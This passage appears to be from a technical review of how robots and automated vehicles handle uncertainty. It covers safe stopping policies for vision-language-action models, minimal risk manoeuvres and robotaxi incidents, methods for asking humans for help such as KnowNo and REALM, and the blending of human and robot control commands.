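BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new standard, notes that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO is now consulting on a committee draft for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a legged robot on a pavement.

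### Training a model to hold still

A robot with power and good balance can still stop badly if a learned policy chooses its movements. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms. They let a vision-language-action model begin a task, then switched control to a copy they had trained not to do the task. They call this switch a takeover, although no person is involved. They tested an early switch, ten control steps after the robot first closed its gripper, and a late one, halfway between that point and the end of the task.

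Some copies that refused a task at the start finished it when they took control partway through. One had learned to return the arm to its home position instead of doing the task. It never turned on a stove when it controlled the arm from the beginning, but it did so in 97.5% of trials when it took over early and in every trial when it took over late. In another task, it never put a bottle on a rack when it took over late, but in 65% of those trials it dropped the bottle or let something else fall.

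The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), changes the recorded demonstrations of the prohibited task. Each training example pairs a view of the scene with the robot's next eight actions. SAFI replaces the arm movements with commands to stay still and repeats the first gripper command throughout. If the gripper was holding a bottle at that point, the new example teaches the model to keep holding it. The model trains on these examples together with unchanged demonstrations of the other tasks, and tries to minimise

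*L* = *L*_fallback + *L*_retain

*L*_fallback is the average difference between the model's actions and holding still during the prohibited task. *L*_retain is the average difference between its actions and the demonstrated movements in permitted tasks.

The table compares SAFI with the original model, the copy that returns home, and gradient difference, which trains a model to move away from the demonstrated actions of the prohibited task. The first three columns of figures are averages over three sets of tasks, and the last covers two of those sets.

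| Model | Finished the prohibited task after the switch | Drops and falls after the switch | Success on permitted tasks | Average movement of held object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 28.7 cm |
| Gradient difference | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 71.6 cm |
| Return home | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% | 27.6 cm |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 3.1 cm |

Both parts of the training were necessary. Without *L*_retain, the model held still but failed every permitted task, and without *L*_fallback, it finished the prohibited task almost every time. With both, success on permitted tasks fell by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the set. On one set, increasing the number of training updates from 100 to 300 raised both the share of prohibited attempts blocked, from 24.7% to 99.7%, and the success rate on permitted ones, from 85.0% to 97.2%.

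The examples also had to come from the right part of the task. When Liu and colleagues changed only the actions before the gripper closed, the model refused to start but still finished at least 98.7% of tasks after a switch. A robot that has learned to stop only at the beginning of a task may therefore not stop when its confidence drops halfway through.

SAFI's hold allowed some movement, averaging 1.5 to 4.8 centimetres depending on the tasks and the time of the switch. When the researchers extended the observation time from 220 to 440 steps in the condition with the most movement, the average rose from 4.8 to 6.6 centimetres, and the share of prohibited tasks that the robot finished rose from 6.9% to 9.4%. All of these completions came from one task, in which the robot gradually lost its grip on a bowl.

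A simple scripted command to hold still did better, with average movements of 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres, though the comparison favours the script because the researchers chose only tasks in which it worked. Even so, when a separate confidence monitor triggers the halt, a designer could send that command without going through the model. SAFI is more useful when the model itself has to detect a task it should not continue. SAFI blocks tasks that designers choose in advance and does not respond to confidence.

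The experiments used one type of model, one training run for each task and no physical robot. Holding still is the wrong response for some tasks. If an object is unstable or the arm is already pressing against something, the robot may need to put the object down or back away. Liu and colleagues leave those responses to future work.

### The minimal risk condition for vehicles

For a self-driving car, the main difficulty is where to stop. When the car cannot continue safely, perhaps because a sensor has failed or it has reached the limits of the conditions it was built for, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. The stable stopped state it is meant to reach is called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the standard definitions for driving automation.

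In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach assumes that less motion means less risk. That is true of the damage a car can do by driving into something, but the assumption also depends on other people being able to cope with a stationary vehicle, and often they can't.

On a motorway, a car that keeps pace with traffic at 30 metres a second is moving at the same speed as the car behind. If it stops in its lane, the car behind approaches it at 30 metres a second. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared travels 45 metres before braking and another 75 while braking, or 120 metres in all. The stopped car has no kinetic energy, but its safety now depends on every approaching driver seeing it in time.

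The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" can also mislead. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) explains that this condition is the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unacceptably risky.

### Robotaxis in the way

Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of automated vehicles that obstructed traffic when they stopped. San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses and trams. That year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, Texas, several robotaxis pulled over because of severe weather but still blocked parts of the road, including a ramp. A delivery robot in Hollywood hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine.

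The North Beach case shows that halting can do more harm as the number of robots rises. Traffic can usually get round one stationary car, but vehicles that share software or a network may all stop for the same reason, as many did during a San Francisco power cut. A halting threshold that balances the errors of a single car can therefore be wrong for a fleet.

Two of the most serious reports need caution. The claim that a robotaxi prevented police from responding to a mass shooting comes from a 2024 hearing in the California State Assembly, and the paper offers no other evidence for it. The other report concerns a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. Tandon and colleagues blame the robotaxi's sudden stop in their text, but their table of incidents describes the robotaxi dragging the pedestrian, which means it moved after the contact. If the table is right, the case is a reason for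 a robotaxi to stay still when someone may be under it.

The Austin shooting is much better documented. Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in the city centre. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. According to the Austin Chronicle, ambulance service commander Roger Patterson told a council meeting that a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the middle of the street about eight minutes later and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* describes a video in which the car blocked the road for more than a minute. A police officer got in, told the remote operator about the shooting and drove the car away.

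The delay does not appear to have harmed anyone. The head of the ambulance service, Robert Luckritz, told CBS News that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected the overall response. The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) also reports no significant hindrance. Crews were already treating people when the car blocked the ambulance, so the result could have been worse if that ambulance had been the first to arrive.

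It is also unclear whether low confidence caused the stop. Tandon and colleagues treat the case as a failure of fallback stopping. Waymo gave Fox News a different explanation, reported in *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*. It said the car met a blocked road on its way to pick up a passenger, began a U-turn and "briefly yielded" when the ambulance appeared. Stopping for an ambulance is normally correct, but a car halfway through a U-turn has to move to let it pass. If Waymo is right, a better confidence estimate might have changed nothing, because the car may have been confident in a rule that did not suit its position.

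Regulators have begun to treat these stops as a safety problem. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licences and emergency response plans. Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution. California went further in October with a rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). One minute can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding, but a blockage like the one in Austin would fall far below California's limit.

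### Leaving the stopped state

Most rules for self-driving cars cover how to stop in much more detail than what happens after the stop. Kröger and Brettin examined this gap for privately owned cars. They listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and a passenger grabbing the controls.

EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave its stopped state only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules include no procedure for a car whose fault remains, or for one that has lost only part of its equipment, such as a backup power supply. In Germany, the remote operator reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes, and may suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that cannot leave by itself.

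If a faulty car stops in a motorway lane, the operator can leave it there, where other traffic may hit it, or try to move it slowly to the hard shoulder. During the move, the connection might fail or the car might swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who expect it to stay still may react badly. Once the car is on the shoulder, the operator faces a similar choice between waiting there and driving on to the next exit.

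Sometimes waiting and moving are both too risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car stopped in a lane has a 0.01% chance of being hit each minute, that moving it has a 0.2% chance of causing a crash, and that the company accepts a risk of at most 0.1%. If a recovery truck will take 40 minutes, waiting carries a risk of about 0.4%, so moving is better. If the truck will take 15 minutes, waiting carries a risk of about 0.15%, so waiting is better. In both cases, the operator could not choose either option under a rule that forbids any action above the limit.

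Real operators do not have such figures. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their reasons for a car to stop in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight people, using yes-or-no questions without probabilities. Their work shows that the dilemma can arise, but not how often. They also point out that the operator may have to rely on data from the same car whose sensors or power supply have failed, and that the decision could create legal problems. If several cars in a fleet are stranded, the hard shoulder may not have room for them all.

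### The case for stopping by default

A robot often halts because it does not understand its surroundings, and a more sophisticated response would require that understanding. Tandon and colleagues, for example, want cars to follow police officers' gestures. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time in controlled conditions, but smoke or bad weather could make it less accurate. A car that mistakes "stop" for "go" might drive into a junction. Stopping avoids this risk because the car does not have to interpret the gesture.

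Stopping also works when communication fails, whereas a robot that has lost its connection can neither ask a question nor hand over control. A robot can be set to stop if a regular signal from its operator or main computer does not arrive. Digit's current safety system brings it to a controlled stop in this way. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protection that does not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake. Such a brake can stop a robot that is wrong but fully confident, which no confidence threshold would catch.

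The incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected do not refute this argument. They looked for stops that caused trouble, so we cannot tell from their list how many crashes other stops prevented. In most of the cases that Kröger and Brettin worked through, the car could reach its stopped state safely.

The record suggests that designers should plan where a robot will stop before it needs to. Kröger and Brettin propose that cars drive only where they can reach an acceptable stopping place, or that they continue a little further to find one. The delivery robot could do the same at a road crossing, leaving the kerb only when it was confident enough of reaching the other side. If its confidence fell halfway across but its sensors still showed a clear path, it would go to the nearer kerb and halt there. It would stop in the road only if it could no longer tell whether moving was safe, and would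 then alert an operator at once.

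## Asking a person a question

A robot in doubt is often missing only one fact and can do the rest of the task by itself. If it doesn't know which of two cups someone wants, it can ask, and a one-word answer is enough. An operator could take over instead, but would then have to reach for the cup, grasp it and carry it, all of which the robot could have done alone.

Requests for help therefore come in several sizes. The table lists them roughly in order of human effort:

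| Request | What the person does | Doubt it can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Confirms or rejects one guess | Whether that guess is right |
| Choice | Picks from a short list | Which of several known plans or paths to follow |
| Clarification | Explains in a sentence | What the person wants, even if no listed option matches it |
| One-step correction | Supplies one short movement | How to make the next movement |
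| Continuous correction | Adjusts one aspect of the movement, such as rotation, while the robot controls the rest | How to perform one part of a skill |
| Takeover | Steers the whole robot for a time | Anything the operator can see and knows how to do |

*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) measures effort by the amount of input a person gives. For a choice, this is the number of options. For a continuous correction, it is the number of directions the person controls multiplied by the number of time steps. For a takeover, it is the number of all the robot's controls multiplied by the number of time steps. With a five-control arm and 12 time steps, choosing between two paths counts as 2, correcting one direction as 12 and taking over as 60. Like the step counts for the cup task, this measure leaves out the time an operator needs to study the scene.

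Small requests also provide less information. The answer to a yes-or-no question removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty on average, and a choice among four options at most 2 bits. Some questions remove more uncertainty than others. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, study a household robot that is told to fetch "the cup" and must work out, with as few questions as possible, that a particular green cup is meant. Suppose there are four equally likely cups, one of them red and two on the kitchen counter. Asking whether the cup is on the counter halves the list whatever the answer, which removes 1 bit. Asking whether it is red removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the likely answer, "no", leaves three cups.

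### KnowNo and the two bowls

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, which asks a question when more than one plan remains plausible. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

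1. A language model proposes four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability it gives to each letter.
3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 examples with known answers, sets a minimum probability. The software removes every option below it.
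4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose. A person who picks E supplies the missing action, and a person who finds no right answer in the list halts the robot.

Suppose the plastic bowl gets a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and the other three options 0.05 each. If the minimum is 0.20, only the two bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and that option had received 0.90, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

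The software compares letters because comparing whole sentences would unfairly favor short ones. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token sentence scores 0.59 and a 20-token sentence scores 0.12, even if both describe equally good plans.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They score each sequence by the lowest probability among its correct steps, so the guarantee covers the complete task. Preparing 400 examples took people about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones, and this work is not included when counting the robot's questions.

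Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced human help by 10 to 24% compared with other methods. The main alternative adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a target. In kitchen tests on a physical robot, both methods chose the right plan in 87% of tasks, but KnowNo asked for help in 67% of them and the alternative in 81%. Without help, the robot chose the right plan in 62% of tasks.

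Many of KnowNo's questions must still have been false stops. It decided alone in only 33% of tasks. If its top-ranked plan would have been correct in 62% of all tasks without help, then in at least 29% of all tasks the robot asked a question even though that plan was already right. Some of those plans would have been right only by luck, as when the robot had to choose between two bowls, and few people would want it to guess when a mistake could put metal in a microwave.

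A weaker language model makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues replaced the model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the answer options labelled D and E whatever they contained. Conformal prediction still met its guarantee, and the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed a person's help in 86% of tasks to make up for the weaker model.

The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If people answered one question in ten wrongly, the success rate of a robot that asked in 67% of tasks could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose including human error in the calibration.

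In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) found that KnowNo, using GPT-4 and a target success rate of 85%, asked a question in 51.3% of tasks with clear instructions. Their own method first retrieves similar past tasks with explanations of which plans were valid, has the model reason from them, and then applies conformal prediction. This method asked in 6.4% of tasks with clear instructions and had a slightly higher success rate, 87.5% against 84.5%.

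They also point out that a robot can be right to ask and still ask a bad question. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, the person has to read past an irrelevant option. KnowNo's list included at least one option that didn't fit the instruction in 51.0% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the new method. When Liang and colleagues dropped conformal prediction and let the model name the valid options directly, the figure on these tasks fell to 5.5% and success rose to 96.5%, but that version offers no guarantee.

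### Telling an unclear instruction from a missing skill

A question helps only if the robot can act on the answer. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo's robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (February 2026) describes uncertainty-aware policy steering, which checks what the robot can do before deciding what to ask.

The robot's policy generates ten possible sequences of movements. A network called a world model predicts what the cameras would see if the robot carried out each one. A vision-language model then describes each prediction in words, such as a block going into the right-hand hole. The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above". A second vision-language model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction removes the implausible ones.

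The options that remain determine the response:

- If only one movement remains, the robot performs it.
- If several options remain, the instruction is probably unclear, so the robot asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot probably lacks the skill, so it asks a person to correct its movements by hand.

KnowNo's options are plans that a language model considers possible, whereas this method's options come from movements the robot would actually make. KnowNo is also calibrated to include at least one acceptable plan in its list, but this method should include all of them, so that the robot doesn't assume a preference the person never stated.

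The vision-language model tends to be overconfident, especially when all ten movements lead to the same result. To counter this, the researchers have it list the person's possible intentions, *θ*, before judging the options:

*P*(option | instruction) = Σ *P*(option | *θ*) *P*(*θ* | instruction)

One of their instructions tells the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. Suppose the model assigns an 85% probability to the user being right-handed, and all ten movements end in the right-hand hole. The right-hand hole then gets a probability of 0.85 and "none of the above" gets 0.15, because no movement would suit a left-handed user. If the minimum is 0.10, both options remain, so the robot asks the user. If the user is left-handed, the robot repeats the check with the new instruction, finds that only "none of the above" remains, and requests a correction. Asking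 takes little effort and prevents either a wrong insertion or an unnecessary session of manual steering.

Asking the model to reason step by step before giving probabilities worked less well. The model found ambiguity too easily, and some versions asked about nearly every instruction.

The researchers gave a physical arm 20 ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in one of two bins. They compared their method with an earlier one, Forewarn, which also has a vision-language model choose among predicted outcomes but does not calibrate its confidence:

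| Method | Right action | Wrong action | Needed help and requested it | Requested help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy steering with questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, after training on corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Questions and calibration cut wrong actions from eight to two. After training on people's corrections, the robot became more skilled but stopped asking for help, and its wrong actions rose to four. The researchers recalibrated after training, but that alone did not prevent these errors. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are a reason to count missed interventions again after every round of training.

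As in the cup task, the method needed less human intervention than the two alternatives when inserting a block and placing a nut. The figures are the average share of steps in which a person intervened:

| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger (human-gated) | EnsembleDAgger (ensemble-gated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
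| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Disagreement about movements can trigger EnsembleDAgger needlessly, because there are many good ways to grip a cup. Policy steering compares outcomes instead, so ten different grips that all put the cup in the right bin do not lower the robot's confidence.

The low rates depend partly on counting each question as one step. An attempt of 100 steps with five steps of steering and one question would have a rate of 0.06, but the rate would be 0.10 if answering took as much effort as five steps of steering. A different count could easily erase the advantage over HG-DAgger in the block task, 0.05 against 0.06, but the large gaps in the table are harder to explain this way.

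The method also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are accurate. If the model predicts that a block will slide into a hole when it would actually jam, the robot will go ahead without asking. Coverage fell slightly below its target in the block and nut tasks, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

### Weighing doubt against effort

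Policy steering chooses between a spoken question and manual correction, but a person can also correct part of a movement. REALM compares several kinds of help by estimating how much uncertainty each would leave. It runs the robot's movement policy repeatedly from the current position (50 times in the tests) and examines the pattern of the predicted paths.

If the paths form two separate bundles, choosing one bundle would remove most of the uncertainty. If they differ mainly in one direction, such as how far the gripper turns, a person could control that direction while the robot handles the rest. If they spread out in every direction, only a takeover would help much. For each kind of help *m*, Hagenow and Shah calculate a value:

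*V*(*m*) = *λ*ₘ (*h*_max − *h*ₘ) / (*h*_max − *h*_min)

Here *h*ₘ is the average uncertainty expected to remain after the help, measured by differential entropy, which is entropy for continuous quantities. *h*_max and *h*_min are the highest and lowest uncertainty considered possible. The penalty *λ*ₘ is smaller for help that takes more effort. In the user study it was 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice between two paths, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for a takeover.

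The fraction in the formula is the share of the possible uncertainty that the help would leave resolved. The table applies the study's penalties to four invented situations, with the remaining uncertainty in brackets:

| Predicted paths | No help | Choice | Correction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.95 (5%) | 0.91 (5%) | 0.86 (3%) | 0.86 (0%) |
| Two tight bundles | 0.70 (30%) | 0.92 (4%) | 0.71 (20%) | 0.86 (0%) |
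| Spread in one direction | 0.70 (30%) | 0.74 (22%) | 0.88 (1%) | 0.86 (0%) |
| Spread in all directions | 0.40 (60%) | 0.48 (50%) | 0.49 (45%) | 0.86 (0%) |

The robot selects the highest value in each row, so it carries on in the first row, asks for a choice in the second, a correction in the third and a takeover in the fourth.

The penalties act as thresholds. Hagenow and Shah assume that a takeover reduces uncertainty to its minimum, so its value is always 0.862. The robot can therefore carry on alone only if its remaining uncertainty is below 13.8%. A choice is better than a takeover only if it leaves less than 9.6% uncertainty, and a correction only if it leaves less than 2.6%. They tuned the penalties by trial and error, in fewer than ten rounds. Like the losses in *CATWAY*, the penalties are a designer's judgement about how much a person's effort is worth.

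In a simulated navigation test with known answers, REALM recognised every point where the robot needed a choice between paths. But it requested help in about 14% of the steps that needed none, and it requested nothing in 11% of the steps that needed a correction. Many of the errors came when the kind of uncertainty changed.

Ten people then used the method with a physical arm that had to pick up a key-shaped part, fit it into a holder and drop it in a red or blue bin. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the part lay, how the holder was turned and which bin was right. A light on the gripper showed which kind of help the robot needed. Participants took over to pick up the part, corrected the rotation at the holder and pressed one of two buttons to choose the bin. For comparison, they also used a version that requested a full takeover whenever the predicted movements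 varied too much.

All ten participants completed the task with both versions, although two had to repeat a trial. REALM required significantly less time and input, and seven participants preferred it. The reduction in input partly reflects how it was measured, because each time step of takeover counted five times as much as a step of correction. The reduction in time is better evidence that small requests help. Switching between three kinds of request did not significantly increase the participants' reported workload, but those who preferred the simpler version liked having more control and only one way to help.

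REALM treats varied predictions as a sign that the robot needs a person. The robot therefore stops unnecessarily when its predicted paths differ but would all succeed, though pressing a button to choose one takes much less effort than steering. Missed interventions are more worrying. In the simulation, the policy sometimes predicted only some of the movements in its training data, so its paths were similar when they should have differed. Hagenow and Shah suggest that future versions let people take over without being asked.

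### Finding the part that is at fault

When several programs work together, the robot also has to decide which of them to ask about. A feeding robot, for example, might fail to pick up a piece of chicken because it misidentified the food, misjudged its position, chose the wrong way to pick it up or aimed the fork at the wrong angle. Asking about the fork's angle will not help if the robot has mistaken the chicken for mashed potato.

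In *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026), a selector chooses the module, or program, that would be most useful to ask a person about. A separate querying rule then decides whether to ask or let the robot act. If the person answers, the answer replaces that module's output and the robot recalculates everything that depends on it.

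Both decisions involve weighing the burden of asking against the chance of failure. The selector used on the feeding robot treats the modules as a chain. Trusting a module adds a penalty of 1 minus its confidence, and asking the person about it adds a penalty that depends on their predicted workload. The selector searches for the route through the chain with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose the program that identifies food has a confidence of 0.4, and the program that chooses how to pick the food up has a confidence of 0.5. Asking a person to identify the food carries a penalty of 0.7, so the selector trusts the first program, which carries a penalty of 0.6. It does ask how to pick the food up, because that question has a penalty of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for trusting the second program. A selector that used confidence alone would have started with the question about the food, which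 is more demanding.

Under the querying rule, the robot keeps asking questions while the expected gain in confidence is at least the cost of the question multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 1, the cost is 0.32 and the person's answer has a confidence of 1, the robot asks about a module with a confidence of 0.5 but not about one with a confidence of 0.8.

In simulations, considering the effort of answering helped most when the modules had similar confidence and some questions were much harder than others. Asking helped little when the modules were backups for one another, since only one of them had to be right. Most of the methods failed more often when working and faulty modules had similar confidence scores.

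Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm that picked up five pieces of food from a plate, with up to three attempts at each. Ten people without disabilities wore resistance bands that limited their movement. They were more satisfied with this system than with one that always asked or one that never did. They also reported a lower workload than when the robot always asked, and more success than when it never asked. In another study with ten people, the researchers gave the robot a faulty food detector. The system then performed the task better, and with a lower workload, than one that asked about the module with the lowest confidence.

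The researchers also tested the robot in the homes of two people who need help with eating, a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. Both preferred the selective system to the alternatives, and their comments show that effort depends on more than the number of questions. One already used a tablet every day and found a few extra questions little trouble, but wanted voice control because touching the screen was difficult. The other was frustrated by the time the robot spent on failed attempts. Not asking for help when it is needed can also add to the user's workload, because the person has to wait to eat while the robot fails and starts again.

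The study involved only two users and a few plates of food, so it cannot show how people would feel after months of daily questions. The method also requires a calibrated confidence score for each module, which Banerjee and colleagues describe as a key challenge.

### Correcting a single step

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may have no separate food detector or skill selector to ask about, but it can still ask for help with its next movement. Kim and colleagues describe this approach in their survey, citing *Ask Before You Act* (2025) by Karli, Kurumisawa and Fitzgerald. When the entropy of the model's action tokens indicates high uncertainty, the robot immediately asks a person for a one-step correction. The model continues after that one movement, whereas in a takeover the person might steer for much longer.

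The method depends on token entropy identifying the right moment to ask. Averaging entropy across a movement's tokens can hide uncertainty about an important one. Suppose a model predicts six of a movement's seven tokens with certainty but gives equal probability to opening and closing the gripper. The gripper token has an entropy of 1 bit, but the average is only 0.14 bits. If the robot is holding a glass over a hard floor, the wrong gripper token would break the glass.

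*INSIGHT* (2025) keeps each token's uncertainty separate and uses it to predict, before each short series of movements, whether the robot should request help. Changes in this uncertainty over time predicted the need for help much better than fixed scores did. Similarly, for the surgical robot, the change in disagreement between networks was more informative than its level. This may also help explain why OpenVLA's token confidence detected failures no better than chance in Godwin's tests.

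Kim and colleagues note that one-step corrections assume the overall plan is still viable. One corrected movement may be enough if a robot tilts a jug too far over the right cup. But if it is pouring into the wrong cup, a better tilt won't fix the mistake, and the robot needs an answer about the goal before anyone corrects its movements.

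## Sharing control by degrees or handing it over

After a one-step correction, the robot carries on alone. If someone has to steer for longer, the robot can combine the person's commands with its own or hand over control completely. The robot's confidence determines each side's share of a movement in blended control and the timing of the switch in a takeover.

### Averaging two commands

The simplest kind of blending, called linear blending, is a weighted average:

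command = *c* × robot's action + (1 − *c*) × person's action

The software averages the robot's action and the person's, weighting the robot's by its confidence, *c*, and the person's by 1 − *c*. The robot acts alone when *c* is 1, and the person acts alone when it is 0. At 0.75, the robot's action counts three times as much as the person's. The software recalculates the average many times a second, so control can shift gradually.

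Suppose a remote operator is helping the delivery robot into a gap that lies 10 degrees to the left. The operator has an unsteady hand and steers 16 degrees left. The robot has measured the gap with a small error and steers 8 degrees left. If the robot's confidence is 0.75, the combined command is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10 degrees, which is more accurate than either one alone. The weighted average works because both are aiming for the same gap and their errors fall on opposite sides of it.

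Suppose a litter bin stands straight ahead, and the robot will hit it on any course within 15 degrees of the centre. The robot steers 20 degrees left and the operator steers 20 degrees right. Either course would clear the bin, but with a confidence of 0.5 the two courses average to zero and the robot drives into it. With 0.75, the robot turns 10 degrees left and still hits it. The blended course is 40*c* − 20 degrees to the left, where *c* is the robot's confidence, so it clears the bin only if *c* is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125. Better calibration would not prevent the crash, because the robot and the operator are both right that their own route is safe.

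Researchers have known about this problem for over a decade. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) pointed out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) added that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used software to search for goal and obstacle positions that make blending fail. The search found collisions even when the human input was nearly optimal, because the human's and the robot's inputs sometimes pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle. Linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

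One remedy is to check the combined motion instead of each command separately. *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) calculates the robot's contribution so that the combined motion stays within limits on speed and distance from obstacles, for any force the operator applies up to a stated maximum. It also shifts control towards the robot when the operator's estimated attention or trust declines. But the method multiplies the robot's contribution by its share of control, so the smaller that share, the less the robot can do about a dangerous command, and with no share it can do nothing. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

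Vision-language-action models make conflicts more likely, because they can learn several good ways to do a task and generate any of them. In *Assistron* (2026), people steered a robot arm to put a grape in a drawer with help from such a model. Blending generally made them more efficient, since the model could assist with several of the arm's movements at once. But linear blending could become ineffective when the model's action conflicted with the person's command. *Assistron* instead uses the command to guide the model while it generates a movement. In the litter-bin example, a model that had learned both routes could then generate the operator's.

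The robot's command may also be older than the person's. The simulated arm in *SAPS* (2026) combines the two 20 times a second, but its vision-language-action model makes a new plan only three times a second. When the commands are averaged, the person's is therefore current, but the robot's may be based on a view of the scene from a third of a second earlier.

### Setting the share by the chance of failure

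In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015) gave an early demonstration of blending based on uncertainty. Their robot arm had to put a peg in a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft production. It followed a preplanned path towards the hole's expected position and could not detect that the real hole was somewhere else. An operator could see the hole through a camera once the peg was close.

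The robot's share of control was 1 minus the probability of failure, where failure meant reaching the surface earlier than planned. The researchers assumed that the surface height varied around its expected value with a standard deviation *σ* of 10 millimetres. At a distance *d* above the expected surface, the robot's share was

*c* = ½[1 + erf(*d*/(*σ*√2))]

The function erf turns a distance into a probability under a bell curve. The formula gives the robot 98% of the control at 20 millimetres from the expected surface, 84% at 10 millimetres and 50% at the surface itself.

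The operator could also feel the robot's confidence through the hand control, which pulled towards the planned path like a spring. The stiffness rose from 10 to 75 newtons per metre as the robot's share of control went from 0 to 100%. Holding the control 20 millimetres off the path took 1.5 newtons when the robot was certain and 0.85 newtons when its share was 50%.

The researchers moved the hole sideways by up to 30 millimetres and ran 70 trials with the arm alone and 70 with shared control. When the hole was more than 6 millimetres off, the arm alone failed in most trials. Shared control succeeded every time, but took 5.79 seconds on average, compared with 4.52 for the arm alone. One operator, who already knew the system, did all the shared trials. The operator never steered alone, so the experiment cannot show whether sharing control was better than handing it over completely.

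Blending weakens the operator's corrections. If the robot has half the control and the hole is 30 millimetres to one side of where the robot is aiming, the operator must aim 60 millimetres to that side for the average to reach it. When the operator and the robot disagreed strongly near the surface, the share of control swung rapidly back and forth. Owan and colleagues stopped this by smoothing changes in the share with a filter that had a time constant of 0.08 seconds.

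Their proposal for combining several kinds of failure sets the robot's share of control to 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities. For independent failures, that product is the chance that all of them happen together, so the formula gives the robot too much control. If two independent failures each had a 50% chance, the robot would get 75% of the control, although the chance that neither happens is only 25%.

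The robot in this experiment gave up control as it approached its target, whereas many designs do the opposite. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot contributes only when its confidence about the person's goal is above a threshold. Its share of control then grows in proportion to its confidence and as it gets closer to the goal. Both designs make sense because the robots are unsure of different things. A robot can usually tell which object a person wants by the time the arm is next to it, but uncertainty about exactly where a hole is only starts to matter when the robot gets there.

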